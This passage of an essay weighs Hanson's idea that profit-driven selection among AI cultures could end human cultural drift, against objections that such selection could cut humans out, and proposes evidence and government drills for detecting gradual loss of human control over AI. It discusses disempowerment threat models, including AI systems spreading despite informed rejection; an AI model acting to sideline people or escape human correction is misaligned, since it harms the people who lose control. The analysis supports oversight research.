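Hanson fears that human norms now drift with little to correct them, and he sees AI as a possible remedy. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that most people oppose letting capitalism control more of human life but seem readier to let it control AI systems. Competition for profit could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end drift. This might not happen if people who love AI systems protect them from the market, or if people who fear AI systems make them follow human culture.

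Hendrycks fears roughly the process that Hanson hopes for, since Hendrycks is concerned with what happens to people and Hanson with whether a culture can adapt and last. One commenter on Hanson's post objected that the obvious way for AI cultures to adapt would be to cut humans out. Ending cultural drift among AI systems also wouldn't correct human norms unless people copied the AI cultures, and a culture that suits profitable software may suit people badly.

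Another of Hanson's Overcoming Bias posts, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, makes the remedy look less certain. He sees no reason to expect the culture of digital minds to drift at a very different rate from ours if they inherit our reluctance to change things and our admiration for cultural activists.

### What would show selection turning against people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely read or watched content AI produces, how many people have close relationships with AI systems, and how well AI can influence emotions or create ideologies. These figures would measure AI's influence, but people might welcome that influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, similarly argues that deferring to AI disempowers individuals only if it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to value judgments or actions that are not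 authentically their own.

Better evidence would be an idea or a type of AI system that keeps spreading even though the people it affects reject it once they are informed. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Twitter's ranking showed users political tweets that they wanted to see less than the ones a chronological feed would have shown them. But that happened because Twitter chose to rank by engagement, and companies are free to choose differently.

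To show that selection had escaped human choice, we would need evidence that people had tried to reverse such a change and failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over society and have no realistic way to regain it. Neither Sydney nor X's algorithm comes close to that. AI companies could modify their chatbots, and X's users could switch to a chronological feed, although the accounts they had followed because of the algorithm still affected what they saw.

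Waiting until an attempt to reverse course fails would be risky, because by then it might be too late to recover. Governments could instead hold regular drills in which a tax office, a school district or a public broadcaster works without its AI systems for a week. If each drill went worse than the last, people would learn, while they still had time to act, that they were losing the ability to reverse course.
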